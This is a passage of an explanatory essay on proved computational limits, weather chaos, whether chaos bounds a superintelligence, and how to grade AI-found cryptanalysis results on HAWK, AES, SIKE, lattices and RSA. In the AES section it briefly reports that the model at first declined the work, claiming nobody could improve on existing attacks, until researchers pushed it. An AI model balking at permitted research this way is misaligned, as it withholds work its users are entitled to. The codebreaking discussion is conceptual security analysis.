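In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable. If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the decider to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly if it ran forever, which is impossible. Engineers can still verify the software that flies an aircraft, because Turing's theorem rules out a universal method but not a proof about a particular program.

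Other problems can be solved, but provably only slowly. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Such theorems show, for instance, that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in n². Building on these theorems, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n-by-n board takes exponential time. Their result doesn't prevent good play on the ordinary board, whose size is fixed.

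Quantum computers have a proved limit too. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching N possibilities in about √N steps, and Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum method can do much better. Searching 2¹²⁸ keys takes at least about 2⁶⁴ steps, or 585 years at a billion steps a second. Because the steps have to follow one another, a million machines would finish only a thousand times sooner. But the theorem assumes that the only way to learn anything about a key is to try it. A cipher has internal structure, and an attack that exploits it can take fewer steps.

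AI systems have begun to add to the proved limits. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved a similar limit for the Fourier transform on the day it proved that 9/4 is the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication. The fast Fourier transform takes about log₂ n operations per sample. The best possible number, for circuits that only add and scale, grows roughly as the square root of log₂ n. For a million samples the two figures are about 20 and 4.5, so, ignoring constant factors, engineers could never reduce the operation count by more than about a factor of 4.5.

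### NP-hardness

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are equal has been an open question since 1971.

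The standard problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions joined by "or", such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that 3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

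To prove that another problem is NP-hard, we only need to show that 3-SAT can be rewritten as a case of it. One example is the problem of inviting as many people as possible to a dinner without inviting any two who quarrel. We create one guest for each option in each clause. Two guests quarrel if they come from the same clause or contradict each other, as "x is true" and "x is false" do. If there are m clauses, a peaceful dinner for m guests exists exactly when the formula has a solution, because the guest list picks one option from every clause without contradiction. Anyone who could plan such dinners efficiently could therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. Researchers have used similar arguments to show that thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and chip design are NP-hard.

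For some problems, even finding an answer close to the best one is NP-hard, which is called hardness of approximation. Setting the variables of a 3-SAT formula at random satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, provided each clause has three different variables. In the late 1990s Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

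### The Unique Games Conjecture

For many other problems, nobody knew how good an efficient approximation could be. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which, if true, would answer that question for many of them. It concerns a network in which every node must receive one of k colors. Each link has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other, which is why the games are called "unique".

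If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. Once one node has a color, the links dictate all the other colors, so at most k starting colors need to be tried. This method fails if the best coloring obeys only 99% of the rules, because nobody knows which ones to ignore. A chain of 500 links would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding all the bad rules. Khot conjectured that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard even to distinguish networks where some coloring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where no coloring obeys more than 1%. He conjectured the same for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

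OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, on October 6, 2026. In January, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, as he recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related questions for seven years. He heard rumors of the proof on September 11, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement. One consequence, which Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes, is that coloring a network so that linked nodes have different colors is NP-hard even if three colors are enough and any fixed number of extra colors is allowed.

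Proofs in this area usually encode each node's color as a long string of bits, so a checker can test a rule by reading only a few bits. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the conjecture, found that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new code with a strange recursive construction. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she calls it "alien craziness" and suspects that a more natural proof may exist.

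Most of the theorem's consequences are limits on algorithms. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible while covering at least one end of every road. A simple method repeatedly picks a road with no camera at either end and puts cameras at both. The best plan must have a camera on at least one end of each road picked, so the method never uses more than twice the minimum. Khot and Oded Regev had shown that, if the conjecture was true, guaranteeing even 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard. A similar limit applies to dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and improving on that guarantee is now known to be NP-hard.

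So in this case better mathematics established a limit and removed none. Before October these prohibitions depended on two unproved statements, and now they depend only on P ≠ NP. Algorithm designers can stop looking for better guarantees, but they have no new program. In August OpenAI had done much the same for the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. As Yuen (2026) notes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, OpenAI's proof that good approximations are hard to find needed no assumption like Khot's.

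### What hardness leaves open

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it rules out only an efficient method that works on every input, including inputs nobody will ever meet. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points from a chip design and proved it was the shortest. The best known route through 1.9 million towns around the world is within 0.05% of a proved lower bound on the length. Chip makers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, because formulas from real circuits have structure that solvers can exploit.

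These successes weaken the claim that computational hardness leaves a superhuman prover nothing to find, but they also reduce what it could gain. A perfect algorithm would shorten that world tour by at most 0.05%. Larger gains are possible only where current solvers are still far from the best answer.

Hardness assumptions may also be false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow describes the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had written that nobody was likely to disprove such assumptions in the near future,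 including a stronger version of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture. Ten years later, AI systems disproved the stronger version of ETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture within three weeks of each other.

OpenAI's algorithm refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) takes about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic published its own refutation the same week, and by late November the consultant John D. Cook had described a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Results that assumed ETH may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

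The refutation brought no faster way to solve any real problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that even the better version of the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Schönhage and Strassen's conjecture that n × log n is the best possible rate for multiplying whole numbers was also false. OpenAI's October 6 release lowered the power of log n from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999, by Aaronson's account. For numbers with a billion digits, that saves less than a trillionth of the work, even ignoring constant factors. A refutation that worked at real sizes would matter soonest in codebreaking, whose difficulty is also unproved.

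### P versus NP in late 2026

P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, but on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from an n × n table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. The determinant's minus signs let terms cancel, which makes it easy to compute. Anthropic proved that the size of any circuit that computes the permanent using only addition and multiplication must grow faster than every fixed power of n.

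In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow calls that result the year's most important in the field but explains why it does not settle P versus NP. Ordinary programs can do much more than add and multiply, so they might easily solve a problem that is hard for algebraic circuits. He thinks P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". The next day Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The proof about matrix multiplication had impressed him most, because he had never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

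They disagree about how soon a proof will come but agree about what it will establish. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowers his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raises it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch gives two reasons for believing P ≠ NP: many people have failed to find an efficient algorithm for satisfiability, and finding one would make every problem in NP easy, which seems too much to hope for. He is clear that neither reason is a proof. The first reason also applied to ETH, which was refuted.

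Mathematicians have proved that several families of techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP. One such barrier involves imaginary computers that get instant answers to some fixed set of questions. P equals NP for some sets but not others, so an argument that works for every set cannot settle the matter. Aaronson thinks the new algebraic proofs get around a different barrier, natural proofs. Effort alone has not been enough so far. In a public attempt that began on November 22, 117 AI agents had 457 lemmas checked in Lean after about 20 hours. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, argues that these numbers do not show an answer is any closer. Given Gasarch's estimate for Unique Games, no expert's predicted date for resolving P versus NP deserves much weight.

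A proof that P ≠ NP would change little in practice, since engineers already assume this. A proof that P = NP might also yield nothing usable. It could show that an efficient algorithm exists without giving one, or it could give one that takes n⁵⁰ steps, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for an input of size 100. In 1973 Levin described an algorithm that, if P = NP, finds solutions in a number of steps that counts as efficient. It runs every possible program in turn, giving more time to the shorter ones, and checks the solutions they propose. But if the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, the search multiplies its running time by about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would become "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". Impractical first versions sometimes improve, as encrypted computation did, so a proof that P = NP would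 still be the best reason yet to look for a fast method.

### Chaos and the weather horizon

A forecaster with perfect equations and unlimited computing still has to start from measurements, which contain errors. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the starting error is e and doubles every 1.5 days, after t days it is e × 2^(t/1.5), and the forecast becomes useless when this passes some threshold. Cutting the starting error tenfold delays that moment by 1.5 × log₂ 10, or about 5 days. A thousandfold cut delays it by about 15 days, and a millionfold cut by about 30. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain with full-scale weather models in "What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?" (2019). Forecasts of day-to-day weather were useful for about 10 days, and a tenfold cut in the starting errors would extend that by as much as five days.

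By this formula, sufficiently good data could still extend a forecast to any length. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this is not true of the atmosphere. Air moves in eddies of every size, and errors in small eddies spread to larger ones and spoil the forecast for them. Errors spread faster from smaller eddies. In the type of turbulence Lorenz considered, the time this takes is proportional to the eddy's size to the power 2/3, so each halving of the size multiplies the time by 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that errors take five days to reach the largest eddies from eddies half that size.

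| Smallest eddies measured perfectly, as a share of the largest | Forecast horizon for the largest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 days |
| 1/2 | 8.1 days |
| 1/4 | 10.1 days |
| 1/8 | 11.4 days |
| 1/1,024 | 13.4 days |
| no lower limit | 13.5 days |

The times form a series with a finite sum, so beyond a certain point even enormously better instruments would extend forecasts by only hours. With his own numbers, Lorenz estimated a horizon of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The argument holds only if small eddies carry enough energy. If energy fell steeply enough as eddies got smaller, every halving would add the same amount of time and there would be no horizon. Aircraft measurements suggest that the atmosphere's smaller motions do carry enough energy, but Lorenz derived the horizon from a simplified mathematical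 model rather than the full equations.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the usual estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks in "Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model" (2025). They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on decades of past weather. For two forecasts a day throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions to make GraphCast's output match the weather that had actually followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at 10 days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

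The experiment shows that a small change in the starting data can keep GraphCast close to the real weather for a month. The method cannot produce a month's forecast, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the change. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When they put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learned system, the error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. The experiment also does not test Lorenz's argument, which depends on the rapid growth of very small errors. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce that growth, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable without limit. If GraphCast has the same defect, that partly explains why it stayed close to the real weather for 30 days.

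### Whether chaos bounds a superintelligence

Writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, Jeffrey Heninger argued that chaos would limit the power of a superintelligence. He pointed out that many systems people care about are chaotic, probably including the human brain, and that no measurement is perfect. Past a certain time, then, no amount of intelligence improves predictions of these systems, so skill at any task that requires such predictions has a ceiling. The opposing view, that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power, often relies on Laplace's assumption that a sufficiently powerful mind could calculate the future from the present.

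One of his examples is pinball. If each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by five, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to about the width of the ball in 12 bounces. Better mathematics cannot remove this uncertainty, and quantum mechanics prevents much more precise measurements.

This is right as a claim about prediction, and it also limits how far one party can get ahead of another. A superintelligence using the same satellites as a national weather service would start with much the same errors. It might extract more from the data, but if current forecasts are good for 10 days and the limit of predictability is near 15, its lead could not exceed about five days.

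Power often does not require such predictions, though. Good pinball players trap the ball on a flipper, which removes most of the uncertainty, and then aim, so they do not have to calculate 12 bounces. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level through turbulence that nobody could forecast, because it measures and corrects many times a second. A city that builds a high enough seawall does not need to know the date of the next great storm, and an insurer needs to know only the frequency of storms. Sensitivity to small changes can even help somebody who can steer. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used the little fuel left in an old spacecraft to send it to a comet, choosing small burns whose effects the gravity of the Earth and Moon would amplify.

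Heninger's ceiling therefore applies mainly to plans that depend on one exact chain of events far in the future, such as a particular storm next month or a particular person's decision next year. He claimed it only for some domains, so these replies are compatible with his claim. But controlling a system also requires observing it and being able to act on it. The NASA engineers could steer the spacecraft because they could track it and fire its thrusters, and no theorem would have replaced either ability.

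## Judging whether a codebreaking result breaks anything

Codebreaking is the most direct way to turn a theorem into practical power, because almost all encryption in use depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. A proof that no efficient algorithm can factor large numbers would also prove that P ≠ NP, so finding one is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust a problem because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. One good idea could end that trust, and no lack of data or law of physics would prevent it.

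Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that some schemes are more exposed than others. Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share a secret key, put data through many rounds of deliberately messy steps, which leaves attackers little structure to exploit. Public-key schemes such as RSA need an operation that is easy to perform but hard for anyone except the key's owner to reverse. Mathematicians know only a handful of structures with this property, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for us to be certain that there are no good attacks left to find.

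Practical attacks are also easy to check. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack program either recovers the secret or doesn't, and that one success affects every system that uses the scheme.

### Five grades of result

News reports use the word "broken" for results with very different consequences. Five grades, from the least serious to the most, separate them.

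1. Theoretical gain. The attack is better on paper but doesn't lower the security of any scheme at the sizes people use.
2. Weakened variant. The attack works on a version with fewer rounds or shorter keys, which cryptographers study to see how much safety margin is left.
3. Undeployed candidate. The attack lowers the security of a full-strength scheme that nobody relies on yet.
4. Deployed system. The attack lowers the security of a scheme in use, but still costs too much to run.
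5. Usable cost. Somebody can afford to run the attack on a system in use.

An attack lets someone read a real message or forge a real signature only if it is practical with the resources an attacker could get. An attack on a deployed system that needs more resources than that can still force the owners to replace the system, because attacks tend to become more efficient. The unpublished weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, which led both companies to speed up their own migration, appear to be of this kind.

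### HAWK

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more important one targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A digital signature proves who sent a message, and only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce it. After 18 months of evaluation, the US standards institute NIST had just picked HAWK as one of nine schemes for the third round of a competition (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*).

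HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points. Steps of (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach every whole-number point in a plane. Steps of (5, 3) and (3, 2) reach the same points, but moving one place to the right now takes two steps of (5, 3) forward and three of (3, 2) back. HAWK's secret key is a convenient description of a grid in hundreds of dimensions, and its public key is an inconvenient description of the same grid. Working out the secret key from the public key is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds.

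HAWK's designers chose a highly structured grid to keep keys short and signing fast. That structure gave the grid an extra symmetry, a way to map it onto itself, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Green had Claude write. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that anyone who found a suitable symmetry could recover the key by searching a grid with about half as many dimensions. Nobody knew whether HAWK had such a symmetry until Mythos Preview found it. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving them can remove up to half the bits of security.

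HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers published as a target for attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work of breaking it at 2³⁸ operations, down from 2⁶⁴. Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). At 2⁶⁴ operations, 67 million times as many, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years.

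The attack is still far from practical against HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions proposed for real use, so the result belongs in the undeployed grade. It nevertheless ended HAWK's candidacy, as the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but it would have reduced the efficiency that was HAWK's selling point.

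The project took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second agent found a way to use it.

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. A human reached similar results later that week. That person may have known by then that an attack existed, which makes the search much easier, so the timing doesn't show that people would have found the attack just as soon without Claude. Green finds it especially worrying that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics. If thorough use of known tools can break a serious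 candidate, a company can apply the same effort to every other scheme for $100,000 each.

### AES and other shortened ciphers

The second July attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 puts each block of data through ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven.

It is a meet-in-the-middle attack. Suppose somebody encrypts a message twice, with two different 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take about 2⁴⁰ attempts. An attacker who knows both the message and the result can instead encrypt the message with every possible first key and store the 2²⁰ outcomes in a table. The attacker then decrypts the result with every possible second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes only about 2²¹ steps but requires a lot of memory.

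In one stage of the earlier attack on seven-round AES, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint, which Anthropic calls the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model also found other savings, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall.

The attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations. The attacker must also get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice under one key. At 16 bytes each, the messages total about 6.5 × 10³² bytes, more than ten billion times what a billion 20-terabyte disks could hold. Cryptography Engineering calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* thought the result was real but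 would not have been worth publishing if a human had found it.

The AES attack also cost about $100,000 in computing, but checking it took much more human time. Anthropic's program checks a recovered HAWK key by signing a message with it and testing the signature with the official software. Nobody can run the AES attack in full. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic recovered all 50 planted keys in tests on full-size seven-round AES, but only by skipping two parts of the attack that were too large to run. Mythos Preview found the method in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month and several hundred hours of work to become confident that it was correct. They also had to push the model to start, because it first responded that nobody could improve on existing attacks.

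Anthropic went on to try other ciphers. The table compares the main results.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Claude | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | weakened variant |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ gates | 2¹⁰⁸ gates | undeployed candidate |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ gates | 2¹⁸² gates | undeployed candidate |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times slower | 2⁸⁹ operations | weakened variant |
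| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ operations | under an hour on a desktop computer | weakened variant |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | more than 2⁹⁰ decryptions | practical to run | weakened variant |

LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices. The improvement on LEA was far larger than the one on AES, probably because cryptographers have studied LEA much less. If so, a superhuman prover would find its first usable attacks on obscure ciphers in cheap equipment, long before it threatened AES.

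### SIKE, a sudden collapse

Unlike HAWK, which lost part of its security, SIKE lost nearly all of it at once. In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE, a post-quantum encryption scheme, to the fourth round of an earlier competition. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

A SIKE secret key is a route through an enormous network. Each node is an elliptic curve, a kind of equation cryptographers often use, and each link is a map from one curve to another. In the smallest version, one party's route has 137 steps with about three choices at each, which makes roughly 10⁶⁵ possible routes. The public key reveals where the route ends. It also reveals where the maps along the route send certain points of the starting curve, so that the two parties can arrive at the same shared key.

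Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 to turn this extra information into a test. The theorem concerns gluing two elliptic curves together into a more complicated object. If an attacker guesses part of the route correctly, the glued object splits apart again, which almost never happens after a wrong guess, so the attacker can work out the route one piece at a time. In simplified form, three choices at each of 137 steps take at most 411 tests instead of 10⁶⁵.

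Longer keys could have repaired HAWK but not SIKE, where they add only a little to the attacker's work. SIKE's designers soon declared it insecure. The attack uses Kani's theorem, which is older than SIKE, so somebody could have found the attack before SIKE entered the competition.

The attack on SIKE needed so little computing power that anyone could run it, but it did little damage because almost nobody relied on SIKE. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they paired it with an older scheme, which still protected that traffic.

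None of the five AI models that Fluri and colleagues tested in July 2026 broke SIKE, although an attack on it had been public for four years. The models were better at identifying the attack than at writing a working program for it in the time allowed.

### The quantum attack on structured lattices

The widely used post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are also based on structured lattices. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A research version of Claude found an attack on lattices of this kind, which Anthropic published on November 30, 2026, after days of false rumors that AI had broken RSA. The attack requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

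Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent its results to several independent cryptographers, who assessed them as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the number of steps in the attack as growing quasi-polynomially, which is much slower than exponentially. Each lattice consists of blocks of size n, and for a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows roughly like n^(c × log₂ n), where c is a constant. This is 2^(64c) for n = 256 and 2^(81c) for n = 512, so doubling the block size adds only about 27% to the bits of security, while it would roughly double them against an exponential attack.

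The attack is useless at real sizes. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which means a c of at least 16 in the simplified formula. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already far beyond anyone's reach. The standards also keep n at 256 and add blocks when they need more security, so the attack's slow growth with n does not directly weaken them. The result is a theoretical gain, even though the standards are widely deployed.

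The constant c might shrink. In the simplified formula, a c of 1 would mean 2⁶⁴ operations, few enough to be a concern if someone had a large quantum computer. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. So people are already using a theorem with no practical value of its own to attack the mathematics behind the new standards, though not yet at the sizes used in practice.

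Some of the same research helps defenders. Anthropic's three companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which make slower schemes but give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. But Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run. NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, which uses different mathematics.

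Outside experts mostly agreed on what the result means in practice. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, also quoted in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026), expects no threat to today's encryption. CIRG advises organizations to keep moving to post-quantum schemes, at the highest security level they can manage, and encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Waiting would be worse, because a much smaller quantum computer could break RSA. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take fewer than a million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, down from an estimate of 20 million in 2019.

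Green wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, since governments and companies are choosing new schemes anyway. He is right about HAWK, because nobody had to remove it from any product, but the argument is weaker for ML-KEM, since most browsers have already switched to it.

### What it costs to factor an RSA key

The best known way to factor a large number N on ordinary computers is to look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. For 3,233, the square of 57 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the square of 4. The factors are then 57 − 4 = 53 and 57 + 4 = 61. For larger numbers, the number field sieve collects a huge quantity of partial matches and combines them into such a pair. Its running time grows roughly as

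exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

In 2020, researchers used this method to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit test number, in about 2,700 core-years, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number in September 2026. On September 19, Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, followed with an 896-bit number, whose factors he gives in *RSA-896* (2026). Claude adapted existing software for graphics processors (GPUs) and coordinated up to 2,048 of them. Antipov notes that this required no new mathematics. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026).

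The formula gives a rough idea of how much harder real keys are. The costs in the table assume $3 per GPU-hour.

| Key | Work compared with RSA-896 | Time at the same pace | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-896 | 1 | 10 days | $0.8 million |
| RSA-1024 | about 30 | about 10 months | $24 million |
| RSA-2048 | about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | nearly a billion years | $28 quadrillion |

*Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same factor for RSA-2048, the usual size today. However, Weis considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to anyone with a data center full of GPUs, according to technews (2026) in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*. Web browsers stopped trusting such keys years ago, but some old equipment still uses them. A government or a large company could factor one at a practical cost, and better engineering rather than a theorem made that possible.

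A theorem could still matter far more than engineering. Suppose a prover found a factoring method with a constant of 1.5 instead of 1.923. By the formula, RSA-2048 would then take about 640 times as much work as RSA-896 did, or 19,000 GPU-years, which a data center with 200,000 GPUs could finish in about five weeks. If the method worked at real key sizes, this fairly small change in the constant would be enough to break RSA-2048 without a quantum computer or an algorithm that counts as efficient in theory.

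Attackers can sometimes avoid factoring. In the simplest form of RSA, multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 gives a valid signature on 6. A method from 2007 exploits this kind of combination to forge signatures without finding the secret key. Nearly two decades later, in September 2026, researchers used it against 1,024-bit RSA, using 1,380 core-years of computation. Bruce Schneier stresses in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* that the attack works only when the signer adds no formatting to the message, which is unusual in practice. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* that it may still threaten some privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare. This possible threat to services in use puts the attack close to the most serious grade.

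### Bugs and stolen keys

Most attackers don't need a mathematical break, because programmers make mistakes and owners lose keys. CryptanalysisBench offers some evidence of how often mistakes are easier to exploit than the mathematics. In each of its 191 tasks, an AI agent reads a scheme's source code and tries to defeat a separate program that holds the secret key. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack.

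The other 142 schemes had almost no known practical attacks. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, ten by exploiting programming errors. Two more had gaps in their written specifications. Only two had flaws in the design itself. In SpoC, encrypting an empty message skips a scrambling step, and two requests are enough to reveal the key. KINDI's designers had published a security proof that relied on a false lemma. A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected that proof.

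Most of these were eliminated early in past competitions, and competition code is often rough, so the proportions may not hold for the software people use every day. But widely used software also has bugs. Anthropic says Mythos Preview had earlier found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys, although the encryption itself was sound. In 2023, hackers with a stolen Microsoft signing key read the email of about 25 organizations, including the US State Department.

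An attacker with a single target will usually find it easier to exploit a bug or steal a key than to develop new mathematics. But programmers can fix a bug, and an owner who discovers a theft can replace the key. A mathematical break works against everyone who uses the scheme, and the only repair is to switch to a different scheme. It also lets the attacker read messages recorded years earlier, which no later repair can protect. Such a break is therefore most useful to an intelligence agency that has stored large amounts of other people's encrypted traffic.

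## Judging whether a mathematical advantage can be kept secret

A secret attack on a cipher is valuable only while other people don't know about it and the target keeps using the cipher. How long that lasts depends on how soon somebody else finds the attack, whether using it gives it away, and how fast the target can switch to different encryption. To use the attack, the holder also needs intercepted messages, computers, and people who can act on what they read.

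A rival who finds the same attack ends the holder's exclusive advantage. If the rival also keeps the attack secret, the target is exposed to both of them. The holder's leverage over new messages ends only when the target changes its encryption.

### Enigma

In December 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the internal wiring of the German army's Enigma machine without having seen one. Enigma passed each letter through three rotating wheels and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. All the operators in a network began the day with the same settings. For each message, the operator chose three letters and typed them twice, so the first and fourth letters sent were encryptions of the same letter.

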